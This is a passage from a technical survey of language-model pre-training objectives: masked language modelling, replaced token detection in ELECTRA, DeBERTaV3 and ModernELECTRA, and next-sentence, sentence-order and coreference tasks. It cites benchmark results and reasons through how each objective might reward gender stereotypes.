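- **Random labels.** Give each hidden token a random label from 0 to 4, and have the model predict it.

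All five objectives used the same architecture, text and number of steps. After fine-tuning, MLM and the combined task both averaged 79.8 on GLUE, followed by first character (76.7), character codes (75.2) and random labels (56.4). The combined task had lost its lead over MLM, and it scored lower than MLM in the two smaller models.

Alajrami and Aletras used nine standard probing tests, each with 100,000 training sentences. They trained a separate probe on every layer, using the vector of the special token BERT places at the start of a text. The table shows accuracy at the best layer of the largest models, averaged over three runs.

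| Property of the sentence | MLM | Shuffled and random | First character | Character codes | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 96.0 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 95.0 |
| Depth of its grammatical tree | 41.5 | 45.2 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 39.6 |
| Its main phrases | 76.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 71.4 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 86.5 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 88.5 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
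| Subject singular or plural | 87.4 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 74.3 |
| Object singular or plural | 83.8 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 84.7 | 70.3 |
| A noun or verb replaced | 61.7 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 |
| Two clauses swapped | 65.5 | 69.2 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 63.3 |

Excluding the objective with random labels, the best and worst objectives were less than four points apart on six of the nine tests. MLM was best on only two. A model trained to predict a remainder after division was better than MLM at encoding whether the subject was singular or plural. Alajrami and Aletras concluded that training data and model size probably matter more than the objective, and that models mainly learn which words occur together.

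One row of the table does not fully support that conclusion. Detecting a replaced noun or verb requires knowledge of which words belong in which contexts, which is the tested knowledge most like a stereotype. MLM scored 11.7 points above the 50% expected from guessing, first character 6.5 and character codes 4.0. The two simpler objectives may teach grammar about as well as MLM while teaching weaker associations between particular words. This is only one test, though, and even MLM did poorly on it.

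The objectives differ more when compared layer by layer. At layer 4, accuracy at detecting swapped neighbours was already 74.1% with the combined task, compared with 57.9% with MLM, and was still at chance with first character. MLM also lost information in the later layers. Its accuracy on sentence length fell from 96.0% at layer 2 to 73.9% at layer 12, while the combined task's fell only from 92.9% to 90.1%. At the last layer, the probe for a singular or plural subject was right 82.3% of the time with MLM and 88.2% with character codes. Comparing only the last layers would therefore make the objectives seem further apart than comparing each model's best layer.

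### What a probe can and cannot show

High accuracy may come from the probe instead of the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a check in which researchers also train the probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorizing. They then calculate

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

Non-linear probes tend to have low selectivity even when their accuracy is high. Alajrami and Aletras used non-linear probes without checking selectivity, although their random-label model provides a rough baseline. In the 52-million-parameter version, the probe for a singular or plural object was right 85.7% of the time with the random-label model and 83.7% with MLM. This is strange because a model should not learn anything about grammar from random labels. The probe alone is unlikely to account for all of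 the accuracy, since an earlier study got only 63.7% from an untrained BERT. Without an explanation for this result, similar probe scores are weak evidence that a model learned the same things from two objectives.

A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the model's original task. A probe might therefore find gender in a model's vectors even if gender never influences the model's predictions.

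The reverse problem is that changing a model's output may leave its vectors much as they were. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, probed BERT, RoBERTa and other encoders for the gender of people in short biographies, and found it easiest to extract from the final layer. Some methods of reducing bias made the output less biased but made gender easier to extract. Even so, a model needs information about gender to interpret "she", and encoding that a biography is about a woman is not a stereotype. A probe for social bias would have to test whether the vectors link gender to an occupation when the text does not.

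### "She" and "he" under simpler targets

In the nurse example, MLM rewards a model for learning that the hidden pronoun is usually "she". A simpler task does the same only if it puts "she" and "he" in different classes. The table shows what each loss rewards, as inferred from the task definitions. It does not report measured bias.

| Task | "she" and "he" | "her" and "his" |
|---|---|---|
| MLM | Different | Different |
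| First character | Different (s, h) | Same (h) |
| Last character | Same (e) | Different (r, s) |
| Token type | Same (stop word) | Same (stop word) |
| Character codes | Same | Same |

First-character prediction still fully rewards guessing "she" after "nurse", but it does not reward preferring "her" to "his" in "The nurse picked up ___ bag". Last-character prediction does the opposite. Token-type prediction rewards neither preference. Character-code prediction gives "she" and "he" the same label by coincidence, because their codes add up to 320 and 205, which are both divisible by five.

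Detecting random words offers almost no reward for learning the stereotype either. Suppose the task replaces 15% of tokens with random words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and the original pronoun is "she" 80% of the time. A "he" in the nurse sentence would then be a replacement about once in 34,000 cases, and a "she" about once in 136,000, so the model can safely call both original. The harder, cluster-based version could restore some of the reward. If both pronouns are in one cluster of about 300 tokens, "he" could replace "she" up to 100 times as often as under random substitution, and the stereotype would become a useful clue. Swapped language modelling keeps all of the reward, because the model still has to name the original word.

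A task that doesn't reward the association when the pronoun is hidden can still reward it when the occupation is hidden. If "nurse" is hidden and "she" is visible, the pronoun helps the model choose between "nurse" and "engineer". Those words differ in first character, last character and character-code remainder, so all three prediction tasks reward the association in that direction. Only token-type prediction doesn't reward it in either direction, since "nurse" and "engineer" are both content words. A token-type model could still learn the association indirectly, if Yamaguchi and colleagues are right about co-occurrence. Alajrami and Aletras did not probe a token-type model, so there is no evidence on how much of the association it learns.

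There appears to be no published test of social bias in any of these models. The 2023 study leaves fairness to future work, and the nearest controlled comparison, in *Seq vs Seq* (2025), covers only MLM and next-word prediction. The first- and last-character models from 2023 would be a good starting point because they are public and trained on the same text. If directly rewarding a model for telling two pronouns apart affects bias, the first-character model should link occupations more strongly to "she" and "he", which start with different letters, and the last-character model to "her" and "his", which end with different letters. The comparison would be imperfect because the last-character model was trained with half the learning rate.

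## Detecting replaced tokens instead of predicting masked ones

Detecting randomly chosen replacement words is a weak training task because a model soon learns to spot them. ELECTRA, by Clark and colleagues, still trains a model to judge whether each token is original, but uses a second model to choose the replacements. These usually fit the context, so the task stays difficult. Encoders trained on this task, replaced token detection (RTD), are among the most accurate at classifying text, but they have done badly at document search, and researchers disagree about why.

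### One training step in ELECTRA

ELECTRA trains two networks together. The generator is a small masked language model, and the discriminator is the encoder that developers use after pre-training. A training step on the sentence "The nurse said she was tired" could go as follows.

1. Hide 15% of the tokens. In this short example, hide "she" and "tired".
2. Run the generator, which gives every vocabulary entry a probability at each hidden position. Draw one token at random from each set of probabilities. Suppose the draws are "he" and "tired".
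3. Put the drawn tokens into the text. The discriminator receives "The nurse said he was tired", with no mask symbols.
4. For every token, have the discriminator estimate the probability that it is original. The right answer is "replaced" for "he" and "original" for everything else, including "tired", because the generator happened to draw the correct word.
5. Add the two networks' losses and adjust the weights of both.

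The generator's loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$, is the ordinary MLM loss, summed over the hidden positions instead of averaged. The discriminator's loss covers all $n$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RTD}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\,y_t \log D_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-D_t)\,\big]$$

Here $D_t$ is the discriminator's probability that token $t$ is original, and $y_t$ is 1 if the token is original and 0 if it isn't. Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} + 50\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RTD}}$. The discriminator's loss has a weight of 50 because a yes-or-no question usually produces a much smaller loss than a choice among 30,000 tokens. After pre-training, developers discard the generator and fine-tune the discriminator.

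The two networks share their token embeddings, the vectors a network looks up for each vocabulary entry before processing context. In a test with networks of equal size, sharing raised the GLUE score from 83.6 to 84.3. Clark and colleagues suggest that the discriminator benefits because MLM trains embeddings well. Each prediction by the generator adjusts the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, while the discriminator adjusts only those of the tokens in its input. An encoder trained with RTD therefore also learns from MLM through the shared embeddings.

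The best generators were a quarter to half the size of the discriminator. One generator predicted 65% of hidden tokens correctly. If tokens sampled from its predictions are correct about as often, only about 5% of the tokens in the discriminator's input are replacements.

### Why this is not adversarial training

ELECTRA's set-up resembles a generative adversarial network, but its generator is trained only to predict the hidden tokens, not to fool the discriminator. The discriminator's loss could not train the generator by ordinary backpropagation anyway, because drawing a token is a discrete step that gradients cannot pass through.

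Clark and colleagues also built an adversarial version, using reinforcement learning to train the generator to produce tokens that the discriminator would misclassify. This version performed better than BERT but worse than ordinary ELECTRA. Its generator predicted only 58% of hidden tokens correctly, and it put most of its probability on a single token at each position, so the replacements had little variety.

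### Where the improvement comes from

With the same amount of computation, ELECTRA scored 85.1 on GLUE and BERT scored 82.2 at the smaller of BERT's standard sizes. The difference was larger for models with 14 million parameters, where ELECTRA scored 79.9 and BERT scored 75.1. The small ELECTRA model reached 76.0 after an eighth of its training.

ELECTRA differs from BERT in three ways: it has no mask symbols, it learns from every token, and its task is simpler. Clark and colleagues trained intermediate versions to separate the effects of these changes.

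| Version | Hidden tokens become | Positions in the loss | Prediction | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Mostly mask symbols | 15% | Original token | 82.2 |
| Replace MLM | Generator's draws | 15% | Original token | 82.4 |
| ELECTRA 15% | Generator's draws | 15% | Original or replaced | 82.4 |
| All-tokens MLM | Generator's draws | All | Original token | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA | Generator's draws | All | Original or replaced | 85.0 |

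Removing the mask symbol added only 0.2 points. Learning from every token added 1.9 points when the model had to predict the original token, and 2.6 when it only had to detect replacements. Detecting replacements instead of predicting original tokens made no difference when the loss covered 15% of positions, and added 0.7 points when it covered all of them. The last comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the task, because all-tokens MLM has an extra output that decides whether to copy the input token, which is close to detecting whether the token is original. Each score is also the median of ten fine-tuning runs from a single pre-trained model, so a difference of 0.2 could easily be due to chance in pre-training.

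Comparing Replace MLM with ELECTRA 15% would be useful for studying social bias. Both models receive the same kind of altered text and learn from the same positions, so a difference in their stereotypes would point to the training task, which is to predict the original token in Replace MLM and to detect whether a token was replaced in ELECTRA 15%. Clark and colleagues did not test for such a difference.

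### DeBERTaV3 and the "tug-of-war" over embeddings

DeBERTa is an encoder from Microsoft that keeps separate vectors for a token's content and its position. Its first version used MLM. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) replaced MLM with RTD, which raised accuracy on MNLI from 86.3% to 88.8% and the SQuAD 2.0 score from 82.5 to 86.3.

They also found a drawback in sharing embeddings. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the RTD loss, each training step moves the shared embeddings $E$ according to the sum of two gradients:

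$$g_E = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}}{\partial E} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{RTD}}}{\partial E}$$

MLM tends to move the embeddings of similar tokens closer together because they fit the same gaps, while RTD tends to move them apart because the discriminator has to detect when one has replaced the other. He et al. call this a "tug-of-war". "She" and "he" would be typical examples of such tokens.

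Giving each network its own embeddings made training converge faster but made the finished encoder less accurate. Their remedy lets the discriminator use the generator's embeddings without changing them:

$$E_D = \text{sg}(E_G) + E_\Delta$$

Only the MLM loss updates the generator's embeddings $E_G$. The function $\text{sg}$ ("stop gradient") leaves their values unchanged but blocks the RTD gradient from reaching them. $E_\Delta$, which starts at zero, holds the discriminator's own adjustments.

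| Embeddings | Average similarity, generator | Average similarity, discriminator | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, as in ELECTRA | 0.02 | 0.02 | 88.8% | 86.3 |
| Separate | 0.45 | 0.02 | 88.3% | 85.3 |
| Shared, with RTD gradient blocked | 0.45 | 0.29 | 89.3% | 87.2 |

Similarity here is the cosine between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. He and colleagues treat the higher values as a sign that the embeddings capture more meaning. However, they averaged over all pairs in a sample of the vocabulary, and most of those pairs are unrelated words. These averages show that the two losses shape the embeddings very differently, but not that MLM brings synonyms in particular together. The accuracy scores are better evidence for the remedy, though it improves accuracy much less than the switch from MLM to RTD did.

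### A fixed generator with a falling temperature

Training the generator takes a lot of computation, even though it is discarded afterward. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Fast-ELECTRA for Efficient Pre-training* that the generator adds 67% to the computation needed for a discriminator the size of the smaller BERT model. They used an existing masked language model as the generator and kept its weights fixed, which cut total computation by 27% for that size and by 21% for a larger one.

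A fully trained generator makes the task too hard at first. In ordinary ELECTRA, the generator starts out weak and improves alongside the discriminator. Dong and colleagues imitate this by flattening the fixed generator's probabilities with a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(v) \propto p(v)^{1/T}, \qquad T = 1 + (T_0 - 1)\,e^{-u/\tau}$$

Here $u$ is the fraction of training completed, $T_0 = 2$ is the starting temperature and $\tau = 0.1$ controls how fast the temperature falls. If the generator gives "she" 80% and "he" 20%, a temperature of 2 changes this to 67% and 33%. The temperature falls to 1.37 after a tenth of training and is almost 1 by halfway, which leaves the generator's probabilities nearly unchanged.

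With this schedule, accuracy on MNLI was 89.1%, compared with 88.4% when the same fixed generator was used without it. The average GLUE score was 88.7, about the same as the 88.5 of a similar model whose generator trained alongside it. Dong and colleagues also tried replacements that needed no generator. Drawing tokens by frequency gave 85.7% on MNLI. Tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 128,000 were so easy to detect that the loss fell to nearly zero and training then failed.

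Replacements can also be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to meaning. In *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast*, Dinh, Vo and colleagues (2026) used RTD to adapt an encoder to three minority languages, one written in Khmer script and the others mostly in Latin script. A weak generator might put a Khmer token into a Latin-script sentence, which the discriminator could identify by its script alone, so they filtered out such replacements. Without the filter, accuracy at sorting articles into categories fell from 92% to 3%, while scores for matching summaries to articles barely changed.

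The researchers suggest that the discriminator may have relied on script instead of learning the languages. A failure in fine-tuning is another possible explanation. Accuracy also fell to near chance when they removed the gradual introduction of the RTD loss, a different part of the recipe, and the encoder had scored just 2% before they adapted it.

### The cost in retrieval

In retrieval, an encoder turns a query and a collection of documents into vectors, and the search returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, introduced ModernBERT, an encoder trained with MLM on 2 trillion tokens, and compared it with older models. They fine-tuned every model on the same search queries and tested it on BEIR, a collection of retrieval tasks. BEIR scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents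 appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Model | Objective | GLUE | BEIR, one vector per document | BEIR, one vector per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | MLM, NSP | 84.7 | 38.9 | 49.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | MLM | 86.4 | 37.7 | 48.7 |
| DeBERTaV3-base | RTD | 88.1 | 20.2 | 47.1 |
| ModernBERT-base | MLM | 88.4 | 41.6 | 51.3 |

DeBERTaV3 beat BERT by 3.4 points on GLUE, but scored only about half as high as BERT on BEIR when each document was represented by one vector. The larger DeBERTaV3 also scored below the larger BERT on this test, 25.6 against 38.9.

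Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, blame the objective. RTD asks the last layer for one bit per token: original or replaced. In ELECTRA the discriminator's output is

$$D_t = \text{sigmoid}(w^{\top} h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the last layer's vector for token $t$ and $w$ is a learned vector. The loss depends on $h_t$ only through the single number $w^{\top}h_t$. The earlier layers need to know what the token is and whether it fits, but the last layer can drop that information once it has the answer. Under MLM, the last layer has to contain enough information to name a word. BERT's 80/10/10 rule extends this to visible tokens.

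Shtopko and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rep, Dukić and Šnajder that fits this account. In that study, ELECTRA's last layer was worse than its earlier layers for judging whether sentences had similar meanings, and removing top layers before fine-tuning helped.

The last column of the table complicates the explanation. DeBERTaV3 was only 1.9 points behind BERT when each document kept a separate vector for every token. If pre-training had permanently removed the content of DeBERTaV3's token vectors, this method should have failed too. Fine-tuning may recover that content from the earlier layers. The models with a vector for every token also learned from the scores of a stronger retrieval model, which might have made the recovery easier.

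### Is the architecture at fault?

DeBERTaV3 and BERT also differ in architecture and training data. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) removed the difference in data by comparing three French encoders trained on the same text.

| French encoder | Objective | Names in text | Question answering | Inference between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 design | RTD | 93.4 | 83.0 | 84.8% |
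| ModernBERT design | MLM | 92.0 | 81.3 | 83.3% |
| RoBERTa design | MLM | 92.0 | 80.4 | 81.8% |

The RTD model did best on all three tasks, although it was trained on the text only once and the ModernBERT design about three times. ModernBERT's small lead on GLUE in English may therefore be due to its training data. However, the RTD model took about 2,700 GPU-hours for its single pass, while the ModernBERT design took 1,300 for all of its training.

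Shtopko and colleagues cite results from the same French comparison on MTEB, a set of tests for text vectors that includes retrieval, clustering and sentence similarity. The RTD model averaged 31.2 and the RoBERTa design 51.7, so different training data alone does not explain the weakness. They report that Antoun and colleagues attributed it to DeBERTa's architecture, suggesting that it lacks a way to combine token vectors into one vector for a document. The good results with one vector per token are consistent with this explanation.

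ELECTRA uses BERT's architecture, so DeBERTa's way of handling position cannot explain ELECTRA's poor sentence vectors. Shtopko and colleagues also cite *Seq vs Seq* for the finding that DeBERTa models pre-trained with MLM do not have this weakness after fine-tuning. RTD is therefore a more likely cause than DeBERTa's architecture, though the architecture could still make the problem worse. None of these studies tested this directly by training one architecture on the same text with each objective and then comparing retrieval.

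### ModernELECTRA's boundary windows

Warner and colleagues suggested combining MLM and RTD. This is difficult in one network because MLM needs mask symbols and RTD needs text without them. At a replaced position, the same vector would also have to indicate that the current token is wrong and identify the original. ModernELECTRA avoids this by never predicting a token from its own vector. It keeps RTD as the main objective and adds a task called boundary-window reconstruction.

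1. For each token, pick a window width between 3 and 12 tokens at random, then a random position for the window, with the token strictly inside it.
2. Take the last layer's vectors for the two tokens at the ends of the window.
3. Mix them according to how close the chosen token is to each end.
4. Use a small extra network to predict the original token from the mixture, choosing from the full vocabulary.

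If the window runs from position $l$ to position $r$ and has width $w$, the mixture for the token at position $i$ is

$$b_i = \text{LN}\big((1-\alpha_i)\,h_l + \alpha_i\,h_r\big), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{i-l}{w-1}$$

where $\text{LN}$ is a standard step that rescales the vector. Suppose the chosen token is "she" in "The nurse said she was tired", and the window runs from "nurse" to "was". The width is 4 and $\alpha$ is 2/3, so the mixture is one-third the vector for "nurse" and two-thirds the vector for "was". To do well, the encoder has to store information about neighbouring words in each token's vector, up to ten positions away.

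The idea comes from SpanBERT's boundary objective, which SpanBERT applies only to masked runs of words. ModernELECTRA applies it to almost every token, in text that contains replacements instead of mask symbols. Shtopko and colleagues chose the window widths by trial. Very short windows made the task too easy, very long ones made it too hard, and training on a single width worked badly at other distances.

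The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RTD}} + 0.003\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{window}}$$

The weight looks tiny because the two losses are on different scales. A uniform guess among the English model's 128,100 tokens has a loss of 11.8 nats, while a 50/50 guess between "original" and "replaced" has a loss of 0.69. A larger weight improved MTEB scores and lowered GLUE scores, and a smaller one did the reverse.

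ModernELECTRA also uses a fixed generator with a falling temperature, as in Fast-ELECTRA, and hides 30% of tokens. The English model, EdgeCoder-31M, was trained on about a trillion tokens. The table compares it with encoders of similar size, using scores that Shtopko and colleagues took from *Seq vs Seq*, the paper that introduced the Ettin models.

| Model | Parameters | GLUE | MTEB average | MTEB retrieval |
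|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeCoder-31M | 31.0 million | 86.0 | 51.1 | 38.6 |
| Ettin-32m | 31.9 million | 83.5 | 50.9 | 39.7 |
| MiniLM-L12 | 33.4 million | 84.6 | 51.3 | 38.4 |
| BERT-small | 28.8 million | 79.0 | 51.1 | 38.1 |

EdgeCoder-31M had the highest GLUE score and scored about the same as the others on MTEB. About four-fifths of its GLUE lead over Ettin came from two of the eight tasks, CoLA and RTE. CoLA involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical, which resembles looking for words that don't belong. RTE tests inference and has only 2,500 training examples.

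A second model, trained on 46 languages, scored 85.1 on GLUE and 43.8 on the multilingual version of MTEB. The MLM-trained encoder mmBERT-small, which has more than twice as many parameters, scored 50.7 on multilingual MTEB. Shtopko and colleagues attribute much of this gap to languages missing from their model's training data.

These results show that an encoder trained mainly with RTD can produce useful text vectors, and they are further evidence against blaming DeBERTa's architecture. They don't show that the window task is responsible, because Shtopko and colleagues did not train the same model without it, which they say was beyond their budget. They also give no figures for the trade-off between GLUE and MTEB. The retrieval score of 38.6 is not comparable with DeBERTaV3's 20.2 on BEIR, because the fine-tuning methods and tests differed.

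### The nurse sentence under replaced token detection

RTD can still reward the model for associating nurses with women, even though the model doesn't have to choose between "she" and "he". Suppose again that the original pronoun is "she" 80% of the time. Suppose also that training hides 15% of pronouns and that the generator draws only "she" or "he". The chance that a pronoun in the discriminator's input is a replacement then depends on the probabilities the generator assigns to "she" and "he".

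| Generator's probability for "she" | Chance that a visible "she" is a replacement | Chance that a visible "he" is a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 24.5% |
| 67% | 2.6% | 18.2% |
| 80% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 95% | 3.5% | 3.4% |

If the generator has learned the corpus's proportions exactly, a "he" after "nurse" is four times as likely as a "she" to be a replacement. The discriminator can therefore lower its loss by learning to rate "he" after "nurse" as more likely to be fake. With random substitution, learning this would barely have lowered the loss, because one pronoun rarely replaced the other.

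A less stereotyped generator would make the problem worse. If it chose the two pronouns equally often, a "he" would be 12 times as likely as a "she" to be a replacement. The flattened probabilities at the start of Fast-ELECTRA training have a milder effect of the same kind. A generator that exaggerated the stereotype to about 95% would remove nearly all of the reward. These figures are inferences from an invented example, and none of the studies in this section measured social bias.

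ModernELECTRA's window task adds another reward. If "she" is still in the text, the encoder can copy it into the vectors of the neighbouring words without using a stereotype. If the generator has replaced "she" with "he", the encoder must still predict "she", and its association with "nurse" helps, as it does in MLM.

The retrieval results also suggest that a low bias score could be misleading. A test that compares last-layer vectors could give an RTD-trained encoder a low score because those vectors contain little information about any words. Biased associations might still be present in earlier layers and return after fine-tuning. Tests based on word probabilities first need a way to convert the discriminator's outputs into those probabilities.

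## Adding tasks about sentence order and repeated mentions

The masking schemes and detection tasks covered so far all train the model to make predictions about individual tokens. BERT also learned from pairs of passages through next sentence prediction (NSP), which most later encoders left out. Researchers have since proposed sentence order prediction (SOP), in which the model predicts whether two passages are in the right order, and mention reference prediction (MRP), in which it links repeated nouns. All three tasks are used alongside MLM.

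### Next sentence prediction in BERT

A model must relate two pieces of text to answer a question from a passage or judge whether one sentence follows from another. MLM doesn't train this directly, so Devlin and colleagues added a task that does.

1. Take a passage, A, from the corpus.
2. Half the time, let B be the passage that follows A in the source. The other half, pick B at random from the corpus.
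3. Join A and B, put a special token in front, and mask 15% of the ordinary tokens as usual.
4. Use the encoder's vector for the special token to predict whether B really followed A.

If A is "the man went to the store", the real continuation might be "he bought a gallon of milk" and a random one might be "penguins are flightless birds". Actual passages are usually much longer. The two passages together can fill all 512 tokens, and as Xia and colleagues point out, a passage may contain only part of a sentence.

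The loss for one pair is the MLM loss plus the loss for the yes-or-no answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} - \log p_\theta(y \mid h_0)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the special token and $y$ is the right answer. NSP trains this one vector to hold information about how A and B relate, so it works at the level of the whole passage. Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence without fine-tuning.

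BERT reached 97% to 98% accuracy on NSP. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, suspected that the task was too easy to teach much. A random passage usually comes from a different document, so its topic is usually different too. A model can tell that a sentence about penguins doesn't follow one about a trip to the store without knowing anything about the order of sentences. MLM already teaches a model about topics, because the topic of a text helps to predict its words.

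### Why two tests of NSP disagreed

Devlin and colleagues trained a version of BERT without NSP, and it did worse. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 84.9% on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and from 84.4% to 83.9% on MNLI. The SQuAD score fell from 88.5 to 87.9.

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite. They trained BERT-sized models on BERT's original corpus with four kinds of input, two with NSP and two without. The table gives the median of five runs for each. RACE is a multiple-choice reading test taken from English exams for Chinese school students.

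| Input | NSP | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passages, as in BERT | Yes | 78.7 | 84.0% | 64.2% |
| Two single sentences | Yes | 76.2 | 82.9% | 63.0% |
| Continuous text that may run into the next document | No | 79.1 | 84.7% | 64.8% |
| Continuous text from one document | No | 79.7 | 84.7% | 65.6% |

Single sentences did worst, probably because the model could not learn connections across longer stretches of text. Both versions without NSP matched or beat BERT's format on these three tests.

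The two experiments may have removed different things. Liu and colleagues dropped the NSP loss and also stopped joining unrelated passages. They suggest that Devlin and colleagues may have dropped only the loss, so half of the inputs still joined two unrelated passages. In those inputs, the words in one passage give little help in predicting the hidden words in the other.

*On Losses for Modern Language Models* (Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz, 2020) separated these effects by training a third model on the same mixture of related and unrelated passages as an NSP model, but without the NSP loss. This model did clearly worse than one trained with MLM on continuous text. Adding the NSP loss recovered some of the lost accuracy on inference tasks, mostly early in training, and did not help on other tasks. That would explain both earlier results. Removing the NSP loss hurts if the inputs still contain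 unrelated passages, including on QNLI, the inference task where BERT lost most. The model does better without NSP when the unrelated passages are removed too.

Over five training runs each, plain MLM averaged 78.1 on GLUE and MLM with NSP averaged 77.5. The gap is about three times the standard deviation between runs, so it is unlikely to be chance. However, the inputs were only 128 tokens long. NSP cuts the useful context in half, which probably does more harm at that length than at 512.

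Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023), in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, thought NSP might be more useful when text is scarce, because a second task could help a model learn more from the same text. They trained encoders on the British National Corpus, which is about a thirtieth the size of BERT's corpus. The average over four GLUE tasks was 88.6 with NSP and 88.2 without, a difference smaller than the variation between fine-tuning runs. On HANS, a set of inference questions on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer, NSP lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 60.5%. One possible reason is that a model can do well at NSP by noticing words that the two passages share. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz also describe this as an easy way to solve the task.

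### Sentence order prediction in ALBERT

Lan and colleagues kept a task about two passages but removed the topic shortcut. In SOP, A and B are always consecutive passages from the same document. The model receives them in their original order half the time and swapped the other half. The topic is the same in both cases, so the model has to use signs of order, such as a full name coming before a pronoun or a cause before its effect. The loss has the same form as for NSP.

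They trained three versions of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT that uses one set of weights for all its layers, and tested each on both passage tasks, including any it had not trained on. The last column averages five fine-tuning tasks, including the three shown.

| Extra task | NSP accuracy | SOP accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | RACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 53.3% | 78.1 | 81.5% | 61.7% | 79.0 |
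| NSP | 90.5% | 52.0% | 77.2 | 81.6% | 62.3% | 79.2 |
| SOP | 78.9% | 86.5% | 80.0 | 82.0% | 64.0% | 80.1 |

The model trained on NSP did no better than chance at identifying the order of two passages, which supports the suspicion that it had learned only about topic. The model trained on SOP classified 78.9% of NSP pairs correctly without training on that task. Lan and colleagues suggest that it detected when two passages did not connect properly. SOP also works at the level of the whole passage, but it adds information about how a text develops.

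The benefit is less clear in encoders closer to BERT. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz's model scored 79.1 on GLUE with a sentence-ordering task and 78.8 without it, a difference of about one standard deviation. Two of the individual test results changed more. Accuracy on RTE, the small inference test, rose from 60.6% to 66.1%, while the score on CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar, fell from 51.5 to 44.1. In the experiment by Samuel and colleagues, SOP barely changed the GLUE average and lowered accuracy on another grammar test from 83.4% to 82.2%. Training on sentence order may therefore make models somewhat worse at grammar, although CoLA scores vary a lot from run to run.

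Training on passages can help, even though NSP failed. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz found a passage task that worked better than either NSP or SOP. They gave the model a batch of passages and trained it to match each one to its continuation by making the special-token vectors of the two passages similar. This raised the GLUE score to 80.3. Adding sentence ordering and a task about which words are important in a document raised it to 81.7.

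Most developers chose the simpler recipe anyway. RoBERTa dropped NSP, and the much later ModernBERT uses MLM without NSP, SOP or MRP.

### Mention reference prediction in CorefBERT

A text usually refers to the same person or thing several times. In *Coreferential Reasoning Learning for Language Representation*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2020) designed MRP to teach an encoder to connect these mentions. To make their model, CorefBERT, they trained Google's pre-trained BERT for another 33,000 steps on Wikipedia with MLM and MRP, without NSP.

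1. Use software to find the nouns in a text, and group the occurrences of each repeated noun.
2. Choose a group at random and hide one of its occurrences. One in five of the words chosen for masking comes from this step, and the rest are random words. Together they make up 15% of tokens, and the 80/10/10 rule applies to both.
3. Compare the encoder's vector at the hidden position with its vectors elsewhere in the text, and give each position a probability of holding the word to copy.
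4. Adjust the weights so that the other occurrences of the hidden noun become more probable.

In "Claire called the nurse, and the nurse thanked Claire", the task might hide the second "Claire". The model should then point to the first one. The probability of copying from position $j$ to the hidden position $i$ is

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp\big((v \odot h_j)^{\top} h_i\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big((v \odot h_k)^{\top} h_i\big)}$$

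where $h$ is an encoder vector, $v$ is a learned weight for each dimension and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For a word of several tokens, the model multiplies the probabilities for its first and last tokens. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRP}} = -\sum_{i \in M}\log\sum_{j \in C_i} p(j \mid i)$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden mentions and $C_i$ is the set of other occurrences of the noun hidden at mention $i$. The inner sum adds the probabilities the model assigns to those occurrences, so any of them counts as correct. If "Claire" appears in two other places and the model assigns them probabilities of 40% and 30%, the loss for that mention is $-\ln 0.7$, or 0.36 nats.

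The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{MRP}}$. A masked mention contributes to both terms, so the model has to point to "Claire" in the text and choose "Claire" from the vocabulary. MLM compares $h_i$ with fixed vocabulary vectors, while MRP compares it with vectors that depend on the surrounding text. This rewards the encoder for connecting information about Claire from different parts of the text, so MRP adds information at the level of the entity rather than the passage.

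The method assumes that repeated nouns refer to the same thing, which is sometimes false, as when one nurse takes over from another nurse. It also ignores pronouns. Ye and colleagues tried using software to link pronouns and other mentions before training, but the resulting model did worse than CorefBERT. They blame the software's errors.

The table compares CorefBERT with BERT at the smaller of BERT's standard sizes. In QUOREF, a question-answering test, 78% of the questions require working out who or what a word refers to. Each of the five coreference tests involves linking an ambiguous pronoun to the right mention.

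| Test | BERT | CorefBERT |
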